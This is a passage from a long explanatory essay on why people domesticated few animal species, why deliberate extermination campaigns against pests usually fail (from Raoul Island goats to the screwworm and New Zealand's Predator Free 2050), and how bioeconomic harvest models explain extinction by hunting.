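This need not contradict Diamond's view that slow growth counted against a species, because the comparison is with mammals in general, most of which are small. A cow grows slowly compared with a mouse but quickly compared with an elephant. The same point explains why body mass made no difference in the other study, where nearly all the species were already big. Milla and colleagues show that people did not simply pick fast growers, and they note that a slow metabolism suits places where food is poor or unreliable. The zoologist Charles Reed, in an essay for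 the Penn Museum, gave a digestive reason for the success of the cattle family. Microbes in their stomachs break down cellulose, and their bodies recycle urea to make protein, so they can live on feed that would starve other animals, and early herders probably had little else to give them.

### Horses and zebras

The horse and the zebra make the best natural comparison because they are close relatives of similar build and people tried hard to domesticate both. Zebras are usually considered too vicious. The Conversation's *Why zebra refused to be saddled with domesticity* recounts Galton's report that Boer settlers in southern Africa repeatedly broke zebras to harness with some success, but that the animals' wild nature kept resurfacing.

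Later attempts to domesticate zebras had wealthy or government backers. ZME Science's *Why zebras were never domesticated* describes the zoologist Walter Rothschild driving a zebra carriage to Buckingham Palace, and the German army trying to replace horses with zebras in East Africa. A photograph in the Library of Congress, taken between 1890 and 1923, shows a man jumping a fence on a tame zebra. Individual zebras could clearly learn to work, but breeding them was harder. Neatorama's *How Dan the Zebra Stopped an Ill-Fated Government Breeding Program* (2019) reports that an American government programme tried to cross a zebra called Dan with horses, but he charged a mare in his paddock and his keepers had to drive him off. He mated with female donkeys, but their offspring were sterile.

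Social structure does not explain why people domesticated horses and donkeys but failed to domesticate zebras. Steklis and colleagues reviewed field studies of wild horses, asses and zebras and found that plains zebras live as horses do, in groups of mares with one stallion and a ranking order. Grevy's zebras live in loose, shifting groups with little ranking, as does the African wild ass, the ancestor of the donkey. The review contradicts the common claim, repeated by ZME Science, that zebras have no family structure or hierarchy.

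Steklis and colleagues think predators explain the difference between zebras and horses. Zebras have long lived among lions, hyenas, wild dogs and human hunters, which would favour animals that flee early, fight hard and exert themselves to their physical limits. On the Eurasian steppe, many large predators died out and the open country gave the remaining ones little cover for an ambush, so horses there could have evolved a calmer response to threats. If so, long exposure to predators might also help explain why none of Diamond's 51 candidates south of the Sahara became livestock.

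The supporting statistic is a correlation of −0.97, across six regions, between the share of horse predators that a region has lost and the number of species there with capture myopathy. But only two of the regions, East and South Africa, have any such species, and zebras live in both, so the correlation mostly reflects the fact that zebras share their range with lions. The study also lists lions as predators of the African wild ass, which people domesticated anyway.

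Lord and colleagues argue that nobody has tested whether zebras can be domesticated, because domestication is evolution over many generations and the trials were badly run and ended within one or two. In the largest trial, the vast majority of the zebras died within a year without breeding. The skeleton of Dan, a captive zebra, is consistent with poor care. The Smithsonian, which holds it, describes unevenly worn teeth, typical of captive animals on an artificial diet, and skull damage from a harness or muzzle.

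A few decades of colonial experiments cannot show that zebras would still resist domestication after a thousand years of selective breeding. For most of human history, horses would have seemed impossible to domesticate too. Hunters at Solutré in France were driving them into a dead end and spearing them tens of thousands of years before anyone bred them.

The difficulty of keeping zebras still helps explain why they are wild today. Lord and colleagues say that zebras are harder to manage in captivity than horses because they do best where people are absent. A herder in ancient Africa whose captive zebras mostly died in the first year would have had few animals to select from, and would have been better off eating the survivors. Diamond's obstacles are better understood as difficulties that a breeder has to overcome in the early generations than as permanent properties of a species.

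### Foxes, fish and laboratory animals

Belyaev's fox experiment tested how many generations of selective breeding it takes to make foxes tame. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut started in 1959 with about 130 foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia, and bred from only the tamest, usually no more than 5% of males and 20% of females. Trut reported in 1999 that foxes eager for human contact, which whimpered for attention and licked the staff, first appeared in the sixth generation. They made up 18% of the pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. The team also bred a line for aggression, and its pups stayed hostile even when tame vixens raised them, so the difference in behaviour was largely inherited.

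Foxes live alone or in small family groups, and most of the starting animals were afraid of people or aggressive. By Diamond's standards they had a bad disposition and the wrong social structure, but ten generations of severe selection overcame much of their fear and aggression.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and two co-authors traced Belyaev's foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders already had tame and white-spotted foxes. That weakens the case that spotted coats were a by-product of Belyaev's selection. The foxes' behaviour did change, but their history alters what one can infer from it. They came from animals that had bred successfully in cages for generations, so the experiment began after the stage at which the captive zebras died. It also depended on a state institute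 that could afford to feed thousands of foxes and breed from a small fraction of them.

Laboratory animals show the same pattern. Although scientists chose them deliberately and had veterinary help and controlled conditions, Lord and colleagues found that nearly all the standard species came from populations that already lived comfortably around people. Fruit flies came from fruit on windowsills, and one common strain of rat came from a meat company's dump. The most successful attempt to breed an octopus for research lasted three generations, and 85% of the animals died. The pattern is partly due to convenience, since researchers collect what is close at hand, but the octopus attempt suggests that animals unused to human surroundings are hard to keep even for experts.

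Fish farming shows how much easier domestication can become. Carlos Duarte and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2007 that people had domesticated about 430 aquatic species since 1900, some 97% of those in cultivation, including 106 in the previous ten years. This is the largest exception to Diamond's claim that modern breeders have added little, though he was thinking mostly of crops and land animals. Several of his obstacles don't apply to fish. One female may lay thousands of eggs, so a farm can start from a few adults, and farmers don't need to lead or ride them. Diet is still an obstacle for salmon, which eat other animals, but industrial fishing and feed mills have made their feed affordable.

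Under Kohl's definition, which requires a population to evolve to serve people better, most farmed fish are at best in the early stages of domestication. In *Levels of domestication in fish* (2014), Fabrice Teletchea and Pascal Fontaine graded 250 farmed fish species on a five-step scale and put 70% of them on the lowest three steps. Many farms still stock their ponds or cages with eggs or young fish from the wild.

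### Reasons to stop at a few

If people could overcome the obstacles to domestication with enough effort, what they stood to gain matters as much as the animal. Reed thought it mattered more. He argued in the Penn Museum essay that people could probably domesticate most birds and all social mammals if they made the effort, and that economics and habit had determined which ones they chose. Young sheep, goats and gazelles he handled were docile and stayed so when well fed. Old male Cape buffalo, which hunters consider among the most dangerous animals in Africa, settled in the gardens of park rangers in Uganda, where boys rode them and women shooed them from the door with brooms.

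Reed's examples include species that people began to domesticate and then abandoned. Prehistoric rock drawings show giraffes with ropes around their necks, and the Swedish postal service once used moose in winter. People in Sulawesi still tame young babirusas, a kind of wild pig. Reed argued that a community with sheep, goats, pigs and cattle already has meat, skins and milk, and would gain almost nothing from domesticating gazelles as well. He conceded that newly tamed gazelles are a nuisance around the house and nervous, a milder form of the panic Diamond describes.

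Tameness alone cannot be enough for domestication. Manatees barely move aside for swimmers, sea otters let people take their young, and many birds on remote islands have no fear of people. Nobody has domesticated any of them. The animals that were easiest to approach offered little that people could not get by hunting them.

The argument about duplicate effort works well for the Near East after about 8000 BCE, but it doesn't explain most of Africa or North America, where for thousands of years hunters had no sheep or cattle to make further domestication unnecessary. Reed argues that hunting took less work than keeping animals, and that people who admired hunters had no reason to treat animals as anything but quarry. That could be true where game stayed plentiful, but it is hard to test because archaeologists cannot easily tell a society that never considered herding from one that tried it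 for a few years and stopped.

Fuller and Denham (2022) report that working groups on the origins of farming concluded that it probably required two conditions. People had to gather a wide range of foods and store and share them at a central place, and a local plant or animal had to have genes or behaviour that already suited it to domestication. The two conditions together fit the cases better than animal traits or culture alone. Settled people encountered wild goats in the Zagros, while African herders already had cattle when they encountered zebras.

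Whether a species is worth domesticating also depends on people's skill. Steklis and colleagues cite Zeder's view that by the time people were domesticating animals on purpose, they could work around traits that would have defeated earlier herders. Their own result for capture myopathy counts somewhat against this view, since they found that the condition hindered domestication even when they included deliberate domestication, though their scale gives that pathway the top score. The past century's experience supports Zeder's view, because fur farmers and fish breeders succeeded with animals that no Neolithic village had the means to keep.

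With some species, people never considered whether breeding them was worth the effort. Reed names the moas of New Zealand and the elephant birds of Madagascar, huge flightless birds that people found easier to kill than to raise. Both are now extinct.

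## Deliberate extermination and why it rarely succeeds

Moas died out after people hunted them for meat, but people who set out to get rid of a species have usually had less success. Australians have shot, trapped and poisoned rabbits and foxes for well over a century, and both are still common there.

Pest control means repeatedly killing or excluding animals to keep their numbers down, as cities do with rats. Eradication means removing every member of a population from a defined area, such as an island, in a campaign with an end date. Deliberate extinction means eliminating a whole species everywhere. Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, insist on the end date because a campaign without one amounts to control. They quote the ecologist John Parkes, who warned managers that killing 99% of the animals counts as failure if they want eradication.

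### Six conditions

Bomford and O'Brien, who worked for an Australian government research bureau, drew their conditions from campaigns against goats on New Zealand islands, coypus (large South American rodents) in England, and human diseases. Eradication is possible only if three things are true:

1. People remove animals faster than the population replaces them, even when very few are left.
2. No new animals arrive.
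3. The methods put every animal that could breed at risk.

Three more conditions decide whether eradication is a better choice than control:

4. People can still detect the animals when they are scarce.
5. The benefits, after allowing for how far off they are, justify the extra cost.
6. The law, politics and public opinion allow the campaign to finish.

When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, in the 1990s, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, despite many large attempts.

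New arrivals undo many campaigns. California had recorded 27 successful eradications of insect pests, but 15 of them were of the oriental fruit fly. Goat control in Australia seems to have suffered because recreational hunters released goats to shoot later. In Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales, rangers believed they had removed every resident fox from 20,400 hectares to protect a rare ground-nesting bird, the mallee fowl. The initial baiting cost $18,000. Baiting the surrounding land to keep other foxes out cost about $16,000 a year after that, and some still got in.

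Extermination requires putting every breeding animal at risk, which is harder than it seems because the animals that survive a method are often the ones it doesn't work on. Some avoid traps or unfamiliar food, and if that wariness is inherited, their young will avoid them too. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, trapping and poisoning could not eliminate the possums, which people had introduced from Australia. Hunters with specially trained dogs found the rest.

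Whether eradication is worth the money depends heavily on how much people value future benefits. In Bomford and O'Brien's example, a campaign costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years, then brings benefits of $8 per hectare a year forever. If a future dollar counts the same as a dollar now, the campaign pays for itself after 30 years. Economists usually discount future money, counting it as worth less than money today. At a 10% discount rate, the costs are worth about $98 per hectare today and the total benefits only about $31. Bomford and O'Brien call the cost figures optimistic for a widespread pest, and note that people dispute which discount rate to use when the benefit is something like the survival of a species.

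Public opposition can stop a campaign that would otherwise work. When the US Navy began shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, the group Give Our Animals Time took it to court, and the navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which didn't work. Some people also have reason to keep a pest. Australian exporters sold the meat of feral pigs, and some Aboriginal communities valued rabbits as food.

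### The last goats

Feral goats under culling can increase by 75% a year. If a herd grows by a proportion *r* over the year, it will shrink only if hunters then remove more than *r*/(1 + *r*) of the grown herd. For goats, that is 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. Bomford and O'Brien give estimates of the rate of increase for four kinds of feral animal, which can be used to calculate their thresholds.

| Feral animal | Yearly increase under culling | Share of the grown herd that hunters must exceed |
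|---|---|---|
| Pig | 86% | 46% |
| Goat | 75% | 43% |
| Donkey | 23% | 19% |
| Horse | 20% | 17% |

Suppose an island has 1,000 goats. In a year the herd grows to 1,750, hunters kill 60% of them, or 1,050, and 700 are left. If the herd keeps shrinking by 30% a year, 28 goats are left after ten years and fewer than one after twenty.

In practice hunters rarely keep up the same rate, because scarce animals take longer to find. If the hunters can find and kill only 40% of the goats once there are fewer than 50, the herd falls to 40 in the ninth year and then grows by 5% a year. When it passes 50, the hunters kill a larger share and cut it to about 36, and the cycle repeats. They will kill around 30 goats in most years, indefinitely. The ecologist Graeme Caughley had such cases in mind when he wrote that most attempts at elimination turned into "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained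 yield harvesting". If the money ran out with 40 goats left, the herd would be back above 1,000 within six years.

The campaign to exterminate goats on Raoul Island, a New Zealand territory of 2,943 hectares, succeeded, but took 12 years. Finding and killing the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and the last five cost $10,000 each. The survivors of each cull had learned to avoid hunters and dogs. With fewer goats grazing, the vegetation grew back and gave them more cover and food. Their birth rate doubled, so the hunters had to kill twice the proportion of the herd to keep it shrinking. Bomford and O'Brien conclude that people should remove a population as quickly as they can.

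Hunters have since found easier ways to locate the last animals. They fit a goat with a radio collar and release it, and because goats seek company, it leads the hunters to the others. This works badly with feral pigs, which are less sociable.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

People have eradicated two pathogens worldwide, the viruses that caused smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle. The arithmetic of eradicating a virus is similar to that of exterminating an animal species. In a population without immunity, one person with smallpox infected roughly five others, so the disease would die out once more than four in five people were immune.

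Smallpox was unusually vulnerable to eradication. It had no host other than humans, so no wild animal could reintroduce it. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and survivors were immune and no longer carried the virus. A single vaccination protected people for years. After the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, health workers came to rely less on vaccinating whole populations and more on finding each case and vaccinating everyone around it. As the disease became rarer, they could put more effort into each outbreak, whereas goat hunters had to spend more and more time searching for the remaining animals.

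The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977. A medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died the next year of smallpox that came from a laboratory. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus. Smallpox is eradicated under Bomford and O'Brien's definition, which covers only wild populations, but it isn't extinct.

Rinderpest killed so many cattle that it caused famines, most notoriously in Africa in the 1890s. International agencies declared it eradicated in 2011. In his foreword to *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (Gregory, Henderson and colleagues, 2014), the ecologist Daniel Simberloff calls this probably the most remarkable success of recent eradication campaigns. One vaccination protected an animal for life, and a later version of the vaccine survived without refrigeration, so vaccinators could carry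 it to remote herds. Wild buffalo caught the disease but could not sustain it for long once nearby cattle were immune. Cattle owners also had good reason to cooperate.

### Islands and mainlands

Attempts to eradicate rats from islands succeed surprisingly often, considering how badly cities do against the same animals. Simberloff counts 344 attempts to eradicate one of three rat species, and 318 of them (92%) succeeded. People have tried to eradicate a vertebrate species from an island at least 1,300 times. The first success seems to have been the removal of goats from Norfolk Island, in the Pacific, in 1857. Eradications have since succeeded on larger islands, including Santiago in the Galápagos, where hunters cleared goats from about 50,000 hectares.

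Rats breed much faster than goats, so breeding rate alone can't explain why rats can be easier to eradicate from an island. Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, point out that a helicopter can spread poison bait over a whole island in one operation. If every rat eats some, none survive to breed or learn to avoid it. Water then keeps other rats from replacing them, provided people check incoming boats. Goats need repeated hunts, often with different methods.

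Some mainland campaigns succeeded where the population was isolated. Trappers eradicated muskrats from Scotland when there were fewer than 5,000 of them, while campaigns on the European continent, where muskrats were widespread, failed. British trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles, and Bomford and O'Brien doubt people would now accept this. Trappers also cleared coypus from England but failed against American mink, although mink breed more slowly than muskrats or coypus. The ecologist Michael Usher thought the mink campaign failed because mink travel much farther, so others soon moved into any area that trappers had cleared.

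A trapper who kills the last animal normally loses his job, so the government also offered the coypu trappers a large bonus for finishing, which shrank the longer they took. Bounties, the traditional method, pay for each dead animal and so give hunters a reason to leave some alive.

Bounties nevertheless helped to remove wolves from Britain and much of western Europe. In the United States, ranchers and government hunters also used traps and strychnine, and by the mid-twentieth century almost no wolves remained outside Alaska and a corner of Minnesota. Wolves usually have one litter a year, and most estimates suggest that a population declines if people kill more than a fifth to a third of it annually. Farmers had also cleared forests and killed off much of the deer and other prey. Wolves survived farther north and east, and when governments began to protect them, they returned to places where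 people had thought they were gone for good. Still, the wolf shows that people can clear a large mammal from most of a continent if it breeds slowly and enough people hate it. Bomford and O'Brien's finding that mainland campaigns fail applies to introduced pests, most of which breed faster.

China's campaign against sparrows involved more people than any other extermination campaign. In 1958 the government named the Eurasian tree sparrow as one of four pests, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes, because it ate grain. Crowds tore down nests, broke eggs, and beat drums and pots to keep the birds from landing until they fell from exhaustion. The campaign probably killed hundreds of millions of sparrows. But sparrows raise several broods a year, and others could fly in from places without crowds. Sparrows also feed insects to their young, so killing them let insects do more damage to crops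 as the country was sliding into famine. Even wiping out the sparrows would therefore have failed to increase the grain supply. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bed bugs on the list.

### The screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. The larvae burrow into living flesh and can kill a cow, a deer or, occasionally, a person. Poison would not have reached every fly, so American entomologists bred screwworms in factories, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft. A wild female mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no young.

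Hunting becomes harder as animals get scarcer, but releasing sterile males becomes more effective. Suppose a region has a million wild males, the population would grow fivefold in a generation if left alone, and planes release nine million sterile males each generation. Only one female in ten mates with a fertile male, so the next generation is half the size. The sterile males then outnumber the wild ones by 18 to one, and the number of wild males falls to about 130,000 in the following generation, then to 9,500, 50 and zero. Sterile males compete less well for mates than wild ones, so in practice planes have to release more.

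By the same calculation, with three million sterile males instead of nine million, a quarter of the females breed successfully and the population grows by 25%. The ratio of wild to sterile flies then rises with each generation.

The campaign had cleared the screwworm fly from the United States by 1966, but the country recorded 473 cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. The United States and its partners later pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia, and kept releasing sterile flies there to stop others from moving north. By Bomford and O'Brien's reasoning, this gave up one of the main attractions of eradication, because the countries to the north stayed free of the fly only as long as someone kept paying for the barrier.

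The fly got past the line of sterile flies in 2023 and spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that those countries had recorded more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people by October 2026. *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) blames organised crime for the comeback. Smuggled cattle can carry larvae past any line of sterile flies.

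On 3 June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) confirmed New World screwworm fly in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. The response seemed to be working at first. Cases fell from 30 in June to 14 in July and 4 in August, and in mid-September Texas was lifting restrictions on infested zones, according to the announcements listed on USDA's *Current Status* page. But Gibbs reports 116 confirmed animal cases by 6 November, up almost 55% in about a week, with infections in New Mexico and Arizona as well as Texas. In *More New World screwworm cases are detected*, Scott (2026) reported on 2 December that cases had risen again in November in all three states.

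Brooke Rollins, the US agriculture secretary, said in June that the country needed 400 to 500 million sterile flies a week, while the only factory in the hemisphere produced 100 million. A second one opened in Mexico the same month. In the 1960s and 1970s the United States had released 500 million a week, but it closed those factories after the campaign succeeded and people no longer saw a reason to pay for them. David Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme, told CNN, in a story KSL carried, that overconfidence had led to the closures.

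### New Zealand's plan for 2050

New Zealand has the most ambitious mammal eradication programme now under way. Its birds evolved without land mammals to hunt them, and many cannot fly. In 2016 the government adopted Predator Free 2050, a goal of removing possums, three rat species, stoats, weasels and ferrets from the whole country. The programme's new strategy, the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), adds feral cats to the list.

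The strategy defines three levels of success. Suppression keeps predators scarce for months or years at a time. Elimination clears them from a large unfenced area of the mainland, with teams ready to catch any that return before they breed. Eradication also requires that they cannot come back, which the country has achieved mainly on offshore islands. According to the strategy, eradication on the mainland will take decades. The government will consider expanding the work nationwide only if research over the next five years succeeds.

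Independent reviewers were more doubtful about most species. Norbury, Glen and colleagues (2024), in *Insights paper*, judged mainland eradication plausible with current methods for possums and perhaps ferrets. They considered it beyond current capability for stoats, weasels, feral cats and the two common rats, as well as for mice and hedgehogs, which are not yet targets. They found no evidence that trapping alone could achieve eradication, although communities often hear that it can. Removing only possums can also increase the number of ship rats, because the two compete for food.

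Feral cats are especially hard to eradicate. Their number is unknown, and estimates start at 2.4 million, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025). Planners left them off the original list for lack of public support. Bomford and O'Brien thought eradicating them was probably impossible wherever people keep pet cats, because pets keep escaping. There is a different objection to eradicating kiore, the smallest of the rats. They came to New Zealand with Māori ancestors, and some Māori value them as part of that history. The department and the Ngātiwai people have agreed to leave kiore on two islands and remove them from others.

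Local results are encouraging. The New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) reports that possums are gone from the Otago Peninsula and that the government is committing $3.9 million to extend the work and guard the peninsula against new arrivals. Ordinary control is also expanding. South Island beech forests dropped trillions of seeds in 2026, which led to a surge in rats and stoats. According to the New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026), the department planned its largest control programme ever, across a million hectares. In such years the animals' rate of increase jumps, so a campaign has to kill a larger proportion of them.

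### Mosquitoes, gene drives and the case for extinction

Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, mostly in Africa, where mosquitoes of the *Anopheles gambiae* group spread it. People have eradicated these mosquitoes from places they had only recently reached. They arrived in north-eastern Brazil from Africa around 1930, and inspectors had eliminated them there by about 1940, searching houses and treating the pools where they bred. A worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria began in 1955 and relied heavily on the insecticide DDT, but the World Health Organization gave up on it in 1969. Mosquitoes in many places had evolved resistance to the spraying, and the campaign had never covered most of tropical Africa.

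Gene drives might make deliberate extermination more likely to succeed. An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half its young. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the young inherit it. Engineers can attach a change that makes almost all the offspring one sex, or makes females infertile, and the population collapses as the change spreads. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to collapse caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes. The mosquitoes spread the drive by mating, so people don't have to find every one, though a mutation that blocks the drive could leave some of them unaffected.

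Once such tools exist, people may have to decide whether they want a species gone. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop of ethicists, biologists and social scientists, concludes that deliberate extinction could be acceptable, but only extremely rarely, and reaches different answers for different species.

Most of the group would accept exterminating the screwworm. The fly causes great suffering to animals and threatens livestock, and its removal from North and Central America had no known serious ecological effects. Its return strengthens their case, because it suggests that only complete eradication would be permanent. One could also conclude from KSL's account that governments should have kept the factories open. South America, where the fly is widespread, is probably too expensive to clear with the existing method.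 A modified strain would help, because its female larvae die unless their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline, so a factory can produce only males. Males need less radiation, which leaves them fitter, and with no sterile females released alongside them, they don't waste matings.

Kaebnick and colleagues think the argument for extinction is arguably stronger for the malaria mosquito than for the screwworm, because of the number of people malaria kills. But they avoid endorsing it, because the aim is to eliminate the malaria parasite, and bed nets, vaccines, better housing and clinics, or mosquitoes altered so that they can't carry the parasite might do that without destroying the mosquito. Eliminating the parasite would also be deliberate extinction, but of a species they think few people would miss.

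Kaebnick and colleagues are firmest about rats and mice. Gene drives could clear these animals from islands where they threaten native birds with extinction, more humanely than poison does. But if a single modified animal reached a continent, the drive might spread through the whole species. The researchers say that neither they nor any other commentators would permit even a local eradication if it carried more than a negligible risk of global extinction. This can look inconsistent, since they would accept the extinction of the screwworm, and introduced rats threaten many more species than the screwworm does. The best reply is that the screwworm does harm wherever it lives, while rats endanger island birds only where people have taken them, and poison already works on most islands. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may also arise because people rank some species lower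 than others, or simply dislike parasites.

They also ask who should decide. They would normally give the most weight to the people who live where a modified animal is released. A global extinction affects everyone, but giving everyone a say could let outsiders from rich countries overrule people in Africa or South America who suffer from the disease or the fly. They offer no formula for resolving this.

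### Has anyone done it to an animal?

An animal was deliberately exterminated only if people killed it to be rid of it, not to eat or sell it, and that killing finished it off. Farmers hated the Rocky Mountain locust, but it probably died out because they ploughed up its breeding grounds, not because they tried to kill it.

The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator about the size of a large dog, comes closer to deliberate extermination. It vanished from mainland Australia some 3,000 years ago but survived in Tasmania, where sheep farmers blamed it for their losses. A land company offered bounties from 1830, and the Tasmanian government paid them on more than 2,000 animals between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936, 59 days after the government gave the species legal protection. Conditions largely favored eradication, since no thylacines could arrive from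 elsewhere and they had few young. But dogs, habitat clearing and possibly an epidemic also reduced their numbers, and zoos and museums paid for specimens. The bounties were also meant to protect sheep, and included no plan to find the last animal.

The Guadalupe caracara, a large brown relative of the falcons, is probably the best example of a species that people exterminated on purpose. It lived only on Guadalupe Island, off the Pacific coast of Mexico. Goat herders there believed that it killed young goats, and they shot and poisoned it, simply to get rid of it, until hardly any were left. Even in this case, the collector Rollo Beck shot most of the last reliably recorded flock, in 1900, for museum specimens, apparently thinking the bird was still common.

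Conservationists may have exterminated a species more efficiently than any farmer has. When they brought the last wild California condors into zoos in the 1980s, they treated the birds for lice. One species of louse lived only on condors, and nobody has found it since. Keepers could catch every bird that carried it, and no other condors remained to reinfest them. Kaebnick and colleagues cite this as an example of conservationists valuing some species much less than others. The keepers wanted healthy condors and probably gave no thought to the louse as a species.

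The Guinea worm could become the first animal deliberately driven to extinction by a worldwide campaign. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny infected crustaceans, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. There is no vaccine or drug that cures it. Health workers have taught people to filter their water and to keep sufferers out of ponds, and human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. The campaign has missed several target dates for eradication. In the 2010s health workers in Chad found that dogs also carried the worm, and hundreds of animals still catch it each year.

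## Extinction through hunting and harvest

Overexploitation, which means taking animals for use faster than they can replace themselves, has wiped out several species that people valued. Russian hunters, for example, killed the last Steller's sea cows although they would have liked to keep eating them. These extinctions are puzzling because hunters have a reason to stop that exterminators lack. The shooters clearing goats from Raoul Island had to kill every goat, but a hunter who wants meat or money does better to stop once a day's hunting no longer brings in enough to justify the effort. Since the 1950s, economists have used a simple model of fishing to work out when that reason is strong enough to save a species.

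### The harvest model

The model puts breeding, natural death and hunting into one equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − qEN

N is the number of animals, t is time in years, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. r, the rate of increase, is the population's yearly proportional growth when nothing limits it. K, the carrying capacity, is the number of animals the habitat can support. E is hunting effort, such as the number of ships at sea for a season, and q, the catchability, is the share of the population that one unit of effort removes in a year.

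The first part of the equation is natural growth, which is small when few animals are left to breed, largest when the population is at half of K, and zero at K. The second part, qEN, is the catch, which Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, call the traditional harvest function in fisheries research. If effort stays constant, the population settles where growth equals catch, at N = K(1 − qE/r). If the share hunters take each year, qE, is larger than r, the population dies out.

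Hunters don't keep their effort constant, though, because they respond to profit. Let p be the price of an animal and c the cost of one unit of effort. A unit of effort then earns pqN and costs c. Where anyone may hunt, which economists call open access, newcomers join as long as pqN is larger than c and drop out when it is smaller. The population ends up where the two are equal:

N = c/(pq)

Suppose a sea can support 100,000 whales, which increase by 5% a year when they are scarce. A whale sells for $10,000, a ship costs $500,000 a season, and each ship catches 0.1% of the whales alive. A ship must catch 50 whales to break even, so there must be at least 50,000 in the sea. Whaling settles at that level, with 25 ships catching a total of 1,250 whales a year. If every ship then gets a better harpoon and catches 0.5% of the whales, the break-even population falls to 10,000. That population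 supports only nine ships and a total catch of 450 a year, even though each owner had good reason to buy the harpoon.

The open-access formula includes neither the growth rate r nor the carrying capacity K. So a slow-breeding whale and a fast-breeding fish with the same price, cost and catchability would end up at the same population size, although the fish would support many more boats.

Whalers reduce the population even further when their ships have no other use. Clark and colleagues found that once the sole owner of a fleet has paid for ships that nobody will buy back, only the running costs affect the decision to keep fishing. The same reasoning applies to competing owners. If $200,000 of the $500,000 is running cost, whalers with the better harpoon will keep hunting until only 4,000 whales are left.

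Even so, c/(pq) stays above zero as long as hunting costs something. Fraser, Roberts and Brock write in *The economics of species extinction* that many researchers therefore doubt that hunting alone often exterminates a species, and think another cause, such as habitat loss, usually contributes. They cite a modelling study which concluded that the Tasmanian bounties alone were unlikely to have exterminated the thylacine.

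### Why an owner might kill the last whale

Open access to a species can lead to its extinction, because a whaler, for example, gains nothing by sparing a whale that the next ship will catch. The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a single owner could also have reason to exterminate a species.

Imagine that one person owns all the whales, that catching them costs nothing, and that money in the bank earns interest at a rate d, the discount rate. If the owner sells one more whale for p, the money earns dp a year from then on. But the population now has one whale fewer, which changes the number the owner can take every year without shrinking it. That number is the natural growth, rN(1 − N/K), and removing one whale lowers it by r(1 − 2N/K). The owner does best where the interest gained equals the growth lost, so that dp = pr(1 − 2N/K). The price cancels out, leaving:

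N = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

With r at 5% and a discount rate of 3%, the owner keeps a fifth of K, or 20,000 whales in the example. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner keeps none, since the whale population can never grow faster than money in the bank. Cherfas, a writer who reported on the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers ruined their own trade until he found the answer in Clark's papers.

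Hunting costs give the owner a reason to leave more whales alive, because whales are cheaper to catch when there are more of them. The table applies Clark and colleagues' rule for an owner with costs to the whales from the example, hunted with the better harpoon.

| Discount rate | Whales kept if catching is free | Whales kept if a ship costs $500,000 a season |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 55,000 |
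| 3% | 20,000 | 34,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 16,000 |

Under open access the number was 10,000, and an owner who cared nothing for the future would end up there too.

Clark published his exact conditions in two 1973 papers, *The Economics of Overexploitation* and *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species*. An owner who maximises present value, the worth today of all future profits, will exterminate the species if catching an animal is still profitable when almost none are left, and if the discount rate is more than twice the population's highest possible growth rate. Sinn describes the profit condition in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (1982), and Struben quotes the discount rate condition in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*.

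The factor of two arises because a spared whale benefits the owner in two ways. It breeds, which is worth at most r a year, and it makes the remaining whales cheaper to catch. That saving is also worth at most r a year, provided the last whale is still worth catching and costs rise ever more steeply as whales become scarce. If the interest rate is above 2r, the owner therefore always earns more by catching every whale and banking the money. Between r and 2r, the answer depends on the costs.

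These are demanding conditions. Struben takes about 10% as the blue whale's highest growth rate, so an owner would have to discount the future at more than 20% a year before extermination was certain to be profitable. Struben also objects that many people cite Clark's result as fact, although it assumes perfectly rational owners. In the standard model, the cost of catching one animal is inversely proportional to the population, so it rises without limit as the population shrinks. Sinn points out that under such costs the last animals are never worth catching, however slowly the species breeds.

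### How hunters get past the floor

Real animals can lose this protection. Some gather in herds or shoals, and Sinn notes that the catch per fisherman may then stay high until the stock is gone. A population may also need a minimum size to survive, because its members can't find mates or fend off predators when they are few. If hunting is still profitable at that size, hunters can doom the species without killing every animal.

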